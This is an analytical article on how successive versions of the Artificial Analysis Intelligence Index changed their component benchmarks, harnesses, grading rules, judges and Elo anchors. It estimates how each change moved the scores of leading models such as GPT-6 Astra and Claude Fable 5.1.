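An answer that misses even one criterion scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives the example of a question about which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, are linked to mutations in a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right subtype, explained its genetic cause and listed its main features. It met ten of the eleven criteria but failed the task because it also presented a related condition as a separate subtype.

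A rough calculation shows how quickly such slips add up. Suppose a task has 13 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 13 is

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

A model that meets 80% of the criteria would pass only about 5% of the time, and one that meets 95% would pass about 51% of the time. Small differences in reliability between good models therefore become large differences in score, which is useful for an index whose older tests could no longer separate the top models. This scoring also suits work in which someone has to find and fix even a single mistake before the document can go out.

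Real mistakes aren't independent, though. Surge AI reported that GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average and passed 25% of the tasks. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed only about 3%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain tasks, presumably because it misread the document and then failed several criteria at once.

When version 4.2 came out, Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2% (166 of 500 attempts), ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% (141) and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2% (131). Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was worth 0.7 Index points. Sol was only ten attempts ahead of Fable 5.1, and two or three tasks could account for that difference, since a model often fails the same task several times in a row.

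### A public test from a company that sells data

GDP.pdf scores are a poor measure of how often a model would answer an ordinary document question correctly because, as Garre and colleagues note, they kept only questions that two models had already failed. This selection could also slightly distort the ranking by putting labs whose models were used at a disadvantage, since the test may target those models' weaknesses. Surge used a pool of models instead of a fixed pair to limit this effect.

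Surge AI benefits if the test is hard, because it sells expert labour and argues that the tests that still separate the leading models are those built by people with deep expertise. It also pointed out that Sol's 30.7% was among the lowest capability scores OpenAI had published for the model. The company therefore has a reason to write difficult questions, but no obvious reason to favour one lab over another. The paper does little to promote Surge's services, since the remedies that Garre and colleagues propose are mostly technical, such as software that preserves a page's structure.

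A more practical worry is that labs could train for the test. All 100 questions are public, along with their documents and criteria, and a company that sells training data could supply a lab with similar tasks. OpenAI was already publishing its GDP.pdf score before the test joined the Index, so it was paying attention to it. But the scores don't look like the result of cheating. The best score on Surge's own leaderboard has risen only from 30.7% in July to 35%, despite several new generations of models, and a model that had memorised the 100 public answer keys should score far higher.

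The judge is an OpenAI model, but that probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's models came first and second. Surge AI uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge for its own *GDP.pdf* leaderboard, where Astra has 34.2% and Sol has 30.7%, slightly more than they got from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 was less than one point behind Sol on Surge's leaderboard in July, while Fable 5.1 was two points behind in Artificial Analysis's September results. Because these comparisons involve different Claude models, the judge or the treatment of the PDFs may have made a small difference or none.

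### GPQA Diamond and its saturation

GPQA Diamond was the only multiple-choice exam left in the Index. It is a subset of GPQA's 448 questions, which experts wrote so that a web search would help little. One GPQA question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and the test-taker has to choose the energy difference large enough to tell them apart.

According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of the GPQA questions right, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on average. Experts in the relevant field got 65%. The Diamond set contains the 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set, compared with 25% for guessing.

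GPQA Diamond still had some room for higher scores in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed three other tests from the Index, but by September it had almost none. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, Astra scored 96.3% at its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at max, so more reasoning evidently no longer helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed with 95.3%. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of 1 September, eleven models scored between 93.2% and 95.5%. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so fewer than five questions separated the first model from the eleventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February, was still first, ahead of many newer models. Vals AI has retired the test for the same reason.

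At a weight of 6%, a three-point lead on the test added only 0.18 points to the Index. Removing the test therefore hurt Astra very little relative to its rivals, even though Astra had the highest score on it.

Some of the models' last few mistakes were probably due to faulty questions or answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical search for wrong answer keys, flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered. On these, stronger models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. That alone doesn't prove the official answer wrong, because GPQA's question writers deliberately included tempting wrong options. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand. One probably had a wrong official answer, one was ambiguous and one merely listed the same wrong option twice.

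Astra scored 96.3%, so it missed about seven questions. If between one and six questions have a wrong official answer, a model that knew all the science would score between 97% and 99.5%, which is one to six questions more than Astra. To score any higher, a model would have to guess the wrong official answers.

### What the Index loses without it

The case for dropping GPQA Diamond is strong if the Index is meant to rank the leading models. But people also use the Index to choose among small and cheap models, whose scores on the exam still differed widely. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 89%, Llama 4 Maverick 69% and Llama 4 Scout 47%. GDP.pdf is much less useful for comparing such models. In July, three of the seventeen models that Surge tested were tied at 2%.

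With GPQA Diamond removed, the Index also lost most of its biology and chemistry. Of the two tests left under Scientific Reasoning, CritPt is all physics, and Humanity's Last Exam is only partly about science. GPQA Diamond needed no judge model, and the tests that do need one grew from 50% of the Index in version 4.1 to 65% in version 4.2, not counting τ³-Banking.

Humanity's Last Exam stayed in the Index, although its faults seem to be worse than GPQA Diamond's. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed physics questions from the exam and corrected for errors in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%, and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76%. These figures don't carry over directly to the Index, because the models in that study had tools, which Artificial Analysis doesn't allow on this exam, and physics is only one of the exam's subjects. But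 they suggest that Humanity's Last Exam looked less saturated than GPQA Diamond partly because more of its questions were faulty. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced it in the Index with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions.

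## The tests replaced in version 4.3

Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10% of the Index) and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA (5%). Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on both new tests. Part of its lead on Terminal-Bench may come from the harness, which Artificial Analysis changed at the same time.

### What a terminal task is

A terminal is a text window for controlling a computer by typing commands. In a Terminal-Bench task, the model gets a written instruction and a computer set up for that task. It types a command, reads the output and repeats this until it treats the task as finished. Artificial Analysis used an earlier selection of tasks that included setting up a web server, modernising a program written in the old language COBOL and recovering a password.

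Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests, as Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Terminal-Bench*. The tests check the final state of the computer, and if any test fails, the task fails. No judge model grades the work, so a model can't earn points with a convincing summary of work it didn't do.

When Merrill and colleagues presented Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 89 tasks, no model reached 65%. In May 2026, the benchmark's developers repaired 28 of those tasks and called the result version 2.1, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). The leading models nearly solved version 2.1 within a few months. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 89% at max effort, matching GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported.

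Fable 5.1 and Astra had little left to gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, Fable 5.1 leads with 91.4% at max effort, and Astra has 89.9% at high effort. Each task was run three times, so Fable 5.1 succeeded in 244 of 267 runs and Astra in 240. A model with a perfect score on this test would have gained less than one Index point on Fable 5.1. The top scores in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) are also close, with less than two percentage points between first and third place, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

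### From 89 tasks to 66

The 66 tasks in version 4.0 come from a new collection rather than from the old 89. The developers released that collection in July 2026 as version 3.0. It had 74 tasks in seven fields, and the best models solved about 34% of them, according to Terminal-Bench. Version 4.0 followed in August. The Index never used version 3.0, so it adopted the new collection and its later repairs at the same time.

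In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team added no tasks, fixed 19 and removed eight others: two that all the latest models could solve every time, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions had become public and two with unresolved technical problems. The team now numbers its releases like software, raising the first digit whenever a change requires every model to be tested again.

Artificial Analysis used these settings for the two versions:

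| Setting | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 66 |
| Runs per task | 3 | 3 |
| Total runs | 267 | 198 |
| Harness | Terminus 2 | mini-swe-agent |
| Limit on the model's turns | 250 "episodes" | 500 steps |
| Time limit per task | 2 hours, or the task's own limit if longer | 8 hours |

To set the new allowances, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they were likely to need, then chose limits high enough not to affect the results. Under a tight time limit, a model can fail a task only because it is slow. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 did better on version 2.1 at high effort than at max, where each attempt took so long that fewer fitted into the time limit. Artificial Analysis had seen no consistent effect from the limits in its own runs of version 2.1. With eight hours per task, the leading models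 now rarely or never run out of time.

All the tasks are public, so labs could train on them. The developers add a marker string to the data to ask labs to leave it out of training, but labs can ignore the request. OpenAI, Anthropic and two other AI companies help pay for the official leaderboard runs.

### Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0

On the new version, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra, 52.0% for Fable 5.1, 49.0% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol. Astra therefore succeeded in 117 of 198 runs and Fable 5.1 in 103. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was worth 0.7 Index points. Fable 5.1 had been slightly ahead on the previous version.

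The test clearly separates the leading models again. Sol and Astra were about one percentage point apart on version 2.1 and 19 points apart on the new version. The top score still left room for improvement in late November, when Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 67.2%.

### How much could come from the harness

Artificial Analysis changed the tasks, the time limits and the harness at once, so its results can't show what each change did. It describes mini-swe-agent as a minimal harness that isn't built for any particular model. The harness gives the model a tool for running commands and always shows it the full record of its work rather than a summary. Terminus 2, from the Terminal-Bench team, wasn't tied to one lab either.

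Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists a second set of results that helps a little. In these runs, most models used their own lab's harness, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The table compares these results, from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, with those used in the Index. The effort setting is max except where noted.

| Model | mini-swe-agent (Artificial Analysis) | Lab's own harness (Snorkel AI) | Difference |
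|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 58.2% ± 2.8 | +0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 57.9% ± 3.8 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% | 53.9% ± 3.2 (xhigh) | −4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 37.3% ± 3.8 | +2.6 |

When each model runs in its own lab's harness, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 nearly disappears. The percentages are consistent with five runs of each task, or 330 in total, which would mean the two models' results differed by one run. At a weight of 10%, that difference would add 0.03 points to Astra's lead on the Index instead of 0.7.

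The 19-point gap between Astra and Sol probably appears because the new tasks are hard enough to show a difference that the old ones didn't. The harness can't be the reason, since the gap is 21 points with Codex.

So the harness could account for nearly all of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, but chance is another possible explanation. The gap between the two models changed by 6.8 points from one set of runs to the other. If Snorkel AI's margins are 95% intervals, and Artificial Analysis's are somewhat wider because it ran each task only three times, chance alone could produce a change of almost eight points. However, both Claude models did worse with mini-swe-agent and both OpenAI models did slightly better, which would be a bit of a coincidence if only chance were involved. The two sets of runs may also have handled fallback differently, which could have affected Fable 5.1's results because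 some of the tasks concern security.

Results from version 2.1 don't suggest that mini-swe-agent generally lowers Claude's scores. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), Anthropic itself used mini-swe-agent to report its models' scores, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 81% and 83% with it, compared with 88% in OpenAI's own figures. Claude models also lost points with Terminus 2. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard for version 2.1 lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 66.1% with Terminus 2 and 69.7% with Claude Code. The switch from one neutral harness to another therefore may not account for all six points that Fable 5.1 lost. Running version 4.0 with Terminus 2 as well would show how much of the drop came from the switch.

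The repairs to the new task collection did not favour OpenAI either. Between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, Snorkel AI's figures rose from 34.1% to 44.5% for Claude Fable 5 and from 42.7% to 53.9% for Opus 5, but only from 34.6% to 37.3% for Sol. The effort settings may have differed. Still, version 3.0 would probably have been the better choice if Artificial Analysis had wanted to make Claude look bad.

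Using one harness for every model is reasonable for an index meant to compare models. But a programmer who pays for Fable 5.1 may well use it in Claude Code, and for them a near tie is the more useful result. Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index for pairs of model and harness.

### What τ³-Banking tested

In τ³-Banking, the model works as a customer-support agent for a simulated financial company, and GPT-5.4 Mini plays the customer. The model must find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents and act on them, for example by opening a dispute or issuing a provisional credit. Some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in the documents. The grading depends mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Each model attempts each of the 97 tasks five times.

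The software company Sierra developed τ³-Banking, which had been in the Index for less than three months. It wasn't saturated, since the best result in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than one percentage point behind.

Artificial Analysis instead justified the replacement by the wider range of work in AutomationBench-AA and by its private tasks, which raised the private share of the Index to 45%. Both are advantages, but τ³-Banking was the Index's only component test in which the model had to deal with another person, even a simulated one. A model no longer loses points for being bad at getting information from a confused customer.

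### Work across simulated business software

AutomationBench-AA is the Artificial Analysis version of a test that Zapier published in April 2026. Zapier sells software that connects other companies' applications, so that a new order in one can trigger an invoice in another. Shepard and Salimans (2026) argued in *AutomationBench* that such work requires coordinating several applications, finding out how to operate each one and obeying company policy, and that earlier tests rarely combined all three.

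The 657 tasks cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The model works in simulated versions of 40 programs, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). It uses each program by sending requests to its API, the interface through which other software can read or change its data, rather than by clicking buttons. It has to discover which requests the program accepts. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading. It attempts each task once and has 50 turns to complete it.

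AutomationBench-AA scores models using nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 per task. Artificial Analysis divides them into objectives and guardrails. An objective is something the model must make true, such as a new entry in a spreadsheet. A guardrail is something true at the start that must stay true, for instance that a certain customer has received no email. A program runs the checks on the final data, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

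### The scoring rule, with an example

For each task, the score is

0, if the model has violated any guardrail

objectives completed ÷ total objectives, otherwise

The "Score" that enters the Index is the average over all 657 tasks. A task that ends in an error counts as zero.

In an invented example, a customer has signed a contract and the model has five objectives: mark the deal as won in Salesforce, enter the amount in a spreadsheet, open a ticket in Jira, tell the sales team on Slack and email a welcome message to the customer's new contact. It also has two guardrails: it must not send the welcome message to the previous contact, whose address is still on file, and it must not change any other deal.

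| What the model does | Score | Task completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all five objectives and respects both guardrails | 100% | Yes |
| Forgets the Slack message but does everything else correctly | 80% | No |
| Completes all five objectives but also emails the previous contact | 0% | No |
| Does nothing | 0% | No |

If a model got these four results on four tasks, its Score would be 45%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a stricter figure, "Tasks Completed", which is the share of tasks on which the model meets every objective and violates no guardrail. In this example, it would be 25%.

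In the third result, one stray email cancels the credit for five correct actions. This strictness makes sense for software that runs unattended, because an unfinished job is usually easier to repair than a message sent to the wrong person. However, the rule penalizes a trivial violation as much as a disastrous one.

Guardrails have a large effect on the results. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of its objectives, but its Score was 48.6%, the best at the time. Every model in that first round violated guardrails, from about once in two tasks for Gemini 3.5 Flash to more than once per task for Qwen3.7 Plus. Some small models now have a perfect guardrail record in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, presumably because they are barely able to change anything, but they don't benefit from it because the Score also depends on completing objectives.

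### The leading scores and the missing one

When version 4.3 came out, Astra led with a Score of 68.5%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 66.7% and GLM-5.3 with 62.2%. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the lead over Grok could easily be due to chance. On the stricter measure, Astra completed 41.6% of the tasks (273 of 657), while Fable 5.1 completed 32.1% (211) and Opus 5 completed 28.3% (186).

In its written summary, Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1's Tasks Completed but not its Score, which is what the Index uses. It says Astra's Score was higher, so Fable 5.1's Score must have been below 68.5%. It must also have been at least 32.1%, because every completed task earns full credit in the Score.

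Two assumptions narrow the range. If Astra, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 were the top three, Fable 5.1's Score was at most 62.2%. If Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Fable 5 had in July, its Score was at least 48.6%. The upper part of this range seems more likely, because Astra earned an average of 46% on the tasks it didn't complete. If Fable 5.1 had earned the same on its unfinished tasks, its Score would have been about 63%, just above the 62.2% limit. Across this range, Fable 5.1 would have trailed Astra by 0.3 to 1.0 Index points on this test.

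### How it departs from Zapier's original

Zapier's own scoring gives no partial credit. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* describes judging only whether the model did the work correctly. The Artificial Analysis version differs by separating objectives from guardrails and giving credit for partly finished jobs, which is why its name includes "AA". Tasks Completed is closer to Zapier's approach. Artificial Analysis uses the tasks from version 1.0.6 of Zapier's test and, like Zapier, doesn't use a judge model.

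Partial credit raises every model's score, but it probably didn't decide the order of Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra leads on both measures, and its lead in the Index would have been about 0.5 points if the Index had used Tasks Completed, well within the range estimated above. Giving partial credit is slightly odd when GDP.pdf is graded all-or-nothing. A half-finished workflow is arguably more useful than a report with an error in it, because the completed steps don't have to be repeated. But somebody still has to find the missing steps, and that may be most of the work in a company with thousands of automated workflows.

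The generous scoring also lets models approach the test's maximum score sooner. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had reached a Score of 79.3% and completed 94% of its objectives. It must have lost most of the remaining points by violating guardrails.

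## Changes to grading

A model's score can change even if the tests and the model's answers stay the same, because Artificial Analysis also revises its grading. Version 4.2 changed the grading of three existing tests, AA-LCR, SciCode and GDPval-AA v2, which together made up 25% of the Index after the reweighting. It also changed the ratings of the newly added AA-Briefcase. Version 4.3 changed how models receive the page images in GDP.pdf.

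### What a change of judge did in August

Version 4.1.1 gives some idea of how much changing the judge models can affect scores. It kept every test and weight but switched the judge on three tests to GPT-5.6 Luna, replacing models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. Most models' scores moved by less than one Index point, but Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

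The new judges may not have caused all of that gain. The same release brought new versions of the τ³-Banking tasks and fixed the test's grader, which had misjudged some attempts in which a model recovered from a problem. The three tests with a new judge made up 30% of the index, and τ³-Banking made up 14%. To account for the whole gain, Muse Spark's weighted average on those three tests would have had to rise by 9 percentage points, or its τ³-Banking score by 19. It seems more likely that both contributed.

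A change of less than a point can still affect the ranking. Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all scored 61 after rounding on 3 September, so a small correction on one test could have put any of them ahead of the other two.

### AA-LCR: sixteen corrected answers

AA-LCR (5% of the Index) tests whether a model can combine facts from several long documents. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of company reports, legal texts or similar documents. To answer one question, the model must find the stockholders' equity of two data-centre companies at the end of June 2023 and calculate the difference.

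Artificial Analysis (2025) hired undergraduates to help write and check the questions. Testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, but mostly agreed with the official answers once they saw them. Every question was answered correctly by at least one tester. This is a decent check on the answers, although a tester who has just failed a hard question may accept a wrong answer too readily.

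Some errors did get through. Two questions concern the same company and quarter, in which net income was $0.19 per diluted share. One asks by what percentage operating revenue decreased from the previous quarter, and its official answer is 0.0153, while the other's official answer is an increase of 8.57%. Unless the questions refer to different kinds of revenue, at least one answer must be wrong. The format of the first answer is also awkward, because a model that follows the instructions will write 1.53%, which the judge has to accept as equivalent to 0.0153.

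In version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys and added a system prompt that clarifies the judge's instructions. The basic prompt only contains an instruction to check whether an answer is consistent with the official one, so the judge has to decide how to treat rounding, units or missing details. The company's announcement doesn't list the 16 corrections, so it's unclear whether they include the two revenue questions.

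Correcting an answer key raises the scores of models that had given the right answer and lowers the scores of any that had matched the wrong one. Strong models should gain on balance. If all 16 old keys were plainly wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only 84%. The best score on the corrected test is higher, at 88.7% for Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*. The clearer instructions could raise or lower scores, depending on whether the judge had been too strict or too lenient.

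The corrections can change the Index only slightly. Each question is worth 0.05 points, so a model that gained credit on all 16 would rise by 0.8 points.

### SciCode: more time for slow programs

SciCode (10%) tests whether a model can write Python code for scientific research. According to *SciCode*, the paper that introduced the test, scientists helped turn 80 research problems from 16 fields into 338 smaller steps. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 7.7% of the full problems in the most realistic setting. The Index uses the 288 steps in the test set and an easier setting, in which the model gets background notes written by scientists and earns credit for each step.

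Artificial Analysis grades a step by running the model's program. Until version 4.2, a program failed if it took longer than 60 seconds, even if it would have produced the right result. This limit was harsh for scientific code, which often has to run simulations or process large grids of numbers.

Artificial Analysis raised the time limit to 300 seconds, isolated the programs from one another and regraded the models under the label v1.0.1. Isolation presumably stops programs that run at the same time from slowing each other down. The new limit matches the default in Inspect Evals' *SciCode*, a version of the test in a collection hosted by the UK government.

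A longer time limit can raise a score but not lower it, since a program that finishes within 60 seconds also finishes within 300. Isolation should mostly raise scores too. If the old limit had wrongly failed nine of a model's 288 steps, the model would gain about three percentage points on SciCode and 0.3 points on the Index. Artificial Analysis didn't say in its announcement how many steps now pass because of the change. Models that write slow code should have gained the most, which is fair if the test is meant to measure correctness but a little generous if users have to wait for the code to run.

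### New sampling and a new anchor for the Elo ratings

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis improved how it chooses which models' work to compare on GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase, and re-anchored the Elo scale to make the ratings more stable. It didn't name the new anchor.

The current methodology describes the sampling on GDPval-AA in two stages. The first spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents to get a rough rating. The second concentrates on models with similar ratings, because a close contest reveals more. The information in one comparison is proportional to

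p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first model wins. For two equal models, this is 0.25. For two models 500 Elo points apart, the stronger one wins about 95% of the time and the value is only 0.05. A judge's verdict on the even match is therefore worth about five times as much.

A distant anchor causes a similar problem. In June, the human experts were the anchor on GDPval-AA v2, at 1,000, and Claude Fable 5's rating of 1,818 implied that it would beat them 99.1% of the time. A win rate of 98.1% would have implied a rating about 130 points lower. Comparisons with other models also help determine the rating, but an anchor closer to the leading models should still make their ratings steadier.

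Changing the anchor shifts every rating by the same amount. In an invented example with three models, model A is the anchor, with a rating of 1,000, and model B is rated 1,200. If the company then makes model B the anchor and fixes it at 1,500, all three ratings rise by 300.

| Model | Old rating | New rating | Old component score | New component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,300 | 25 | 40 |
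| B | 1,200 | 1,500 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 1,350 | 1,650 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

Model C is 150 points ahead of model B on both scales, so it would beat B about 70% of the time on either. Under the usual conversion rule, all three models gain 15 points on the component, or 1.5 Index points at a weight of 10%, and their order stays the same.

New sampling produces new verdicts, which can change the order of models, though probably only of those that were already close. For example, Astra's lead over Sol on AA-Briefcase was about 85 Elo points on 4 September and about 90 five days later, when Artificial Analysis rewrote its Astra article. Five Elo points on that test equal 0.04 Index points.

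### Page images in GDP.pdf

Some GDP.pdf documents exceed labs' limits on the number or size of page images in a request. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis began resizing images in more of these cases so that the model would receive them.

The company now makes page images at 150 dots per inch and lowers the resolution to as little as 72 if necessary. If a lab limits the number of images, the company puts two to four pages into each one. If the images still don't fit, the model gets only the text.

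One would expect the upgrade to help models that had been missing images, particularly on questions about charts. It might do nothing for a model that had already received them all, or even hurt it slightly if the pictures became harder to read. The published scores went down:

| Model | Version 4.2 | After version 4.3 | Approximate effect on the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.2% | 31% | −0.2 points |
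| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.2% | 27% | −0.1 points |

The upgrade may be the cause, but that is an inference. Artificial Analysis gave no reason for the lower figures in its 9 September article, and it didn't mention the image change in its announcement of version 4.3. The change appears only in the methodology's version history.

Chance could also explain the fall if the company ran the models again. Astra passed 166 of 500 attempts the first time and about 155 the second. If the attempts were independent, two runs of the same model would often differ by two or three percentage points. The real variation is probably smaller, because a model tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time, but it could easily account for a drop of one or two percentage points. The lower score didn't help Astra reach the tie. If Fable 5.1 stayed at 26.2%, Astra's advantage on this test shrank from 0.7 to about 0.5 Index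 points.

### Two more revisions after the tie

Later in September, version 4.3.1 switched to newer judges for comparing two models' work on GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase. The new judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The switch came after Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on 7 September, so it didn't affect that result. The panel that checks AA-Briefcase work against a rubric stayed the same.

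Version 4.3.2, released in September or early October, changed how Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA now both use Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who pick the wrong winner. AA-Briefcase kept its anchor, but GDPval-AA's changed from human experts at 1,000 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. The new anchor is much closer to the leading models, but readers can no longer take a rating of 1,000 to mean expert level. The company says the order of the models is "largely preserved", so a few may have changed places.

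Together, these changes lowered the GDPval-AA ratings of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On 1 September, the two models were rated 1,853 and 1,824. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which reflects all the changes since then, lists them at 1,767 and 1,730. The drops of 86 and 94 points are nearly equal, as one would expect if the anchor was the main cause. Because GDPval-AA has a weight of 10%, either drop lowers a model's Index score by less than half a point. The gap between the two models grew from 29 to 37 points, but this increase means little because each of the newer ratings has a margin of ±18 points.

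### Whether judges favour their own lab's models

A judge could prefer its own lab's style even if it isn't told which model did the work. The little direct evidence on this comes from Artificial Analysis itself, which checked for such a preference on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work outside the Index, with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. It reported "minimal bias", but its methodology gives no figures. Those judges also mark yes-or-no criteria, which leaves less room for taste than deciding which of two reports looks more professional. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about the rubric on AA-Briefcase, but less so about the comparisons.

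The GDPval-AA leaderboard is as ambiguous as AA-Briefcase's. Anthropic has nine of the top fifteen entries and OpenAI has none, although both labs have a judge on the panel. Second and third place go to Meta and Moonshot (which makes Kimi), neither of which has a judge.

Drawing one of three judges at random for each comparison reduces the effect of a judge's bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose one judge always picks its own lab's model and the other two are fair. If the two models are equally good, the favoured one wins 67% of the comparisons instead of 50%. Having all three judges vote would raise that to 75%, because the biased judge needs only one of the others to agree. Voting works better when the models are far apart. If a fair judge would pick the favoured model only 10% of the time, that model wins 19% of comparisons under voting but 40% with a single drawn judge. Since the sampling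 concentrates on close matches, drawing one judge is a reasonable choice. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash makes every comparison on GDPval-AA tasks with audio or video files, so any bias it has there is undiluted.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, is the only grader for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which together make up 30% of versions 4.2 and 4.3. The November methodology also lists Luna as the grader for GDP.pdf, which brings Luna's share to 40%. That is a larger share of the Index than the mixed panels grade.

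Luna has less opportunity for favouritism because it checks answers against a reference or a fixed criterion. The August results don't suggest favouritism either, since a Meta model gained the most.

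## How GPT-6 Astra moved from fifth place to a tie for first

The two revisions lowered the scores of all the leading models, but Astra lost eight points while its rivals lost between 12 and 14.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 54 | 51 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | – | 48 | −14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | – | 50 | −12 |
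| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 51 | 47 | −14 |

The version 4.2 column is less well documented than the other two. In the text of its announcement, Artificial Analysis gives the order of the leaders and Astra's four-point gain over Sol, but no totals. The totals in the column still fit the test results. In version 4.3, the harder Terminal-Bench lowered Fable 5.1's total by 3.9 points, and the total fell by four. Astra lost about 3.1 points from the same change but gained at least 0.9 from AutomationBench-AA, and its total fell by two.

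### What "fifth" meant

On 3 September, Astra was tied with Sol and Grok 4.6 at 61 points, behind four other models. One of the four, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, had entered the Index at 62 a day earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and was available only to Meta's partners. Excluding Muse Spark, Astra was tied for fourth.

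That count includes each model once, at its best effort setting. Astra ranks lower if each effort setting counts separately. Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting, for example, scored 65 and would take its own place above Astra.

Astra's rank made its position look worse than it was. Only one point separated third place from seventh, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Astra had to gain about one point on Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5 and two on Opus 5 to reach second place, and five on Fable 5.1 to tie for first.

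### Why every score fell

The revisions moved weight from tests on which the leading models did well to tests on which they did badly. In version 4.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 gave up six percentage points of weight and GDP.pdf received ten. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on the first and got 26.2% on the second. Moving six points of weight between those two tests lowers its total by

0.06 × (91.4 − 26.2) ≈ 3.9

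Astra had 89.9% and 33.2%, so the same change lowers its score by 3.4 points, half a point less than Fable 5.1's drop.

Each model's total depends on its own results, so one model's rise can lower another's rank without lowering its total. If OpenAI had never released Astra, Fable 5.1 would still have had about 53 points in version 4.3. The two tests with Elo ratings are a partial exception because one model's win is another's loss, but a single new opponent has little effect on a rating based on comparisons with many models.

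### Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol

The lead of one model over another is also a weighted sum:

lead = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + wₙ × dₙ

Here d is the difference between the two models' results on a test. Astra's lead over Sol was 0 points in version 4.1.1, 4 in version 4.2 and 6 in version 4.3. The table shows how much of that lead comes from tests with published differences. A gap of 20 Elo points counts as one component point.

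| Test | Astra minus Sol | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | +41 points | +1.64 | +2.05 | +2.05 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 points | +0.32 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | about −45 Elo | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | about +1 point | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | +85, later +90 Elo | – | +0.64 | +0.68 |
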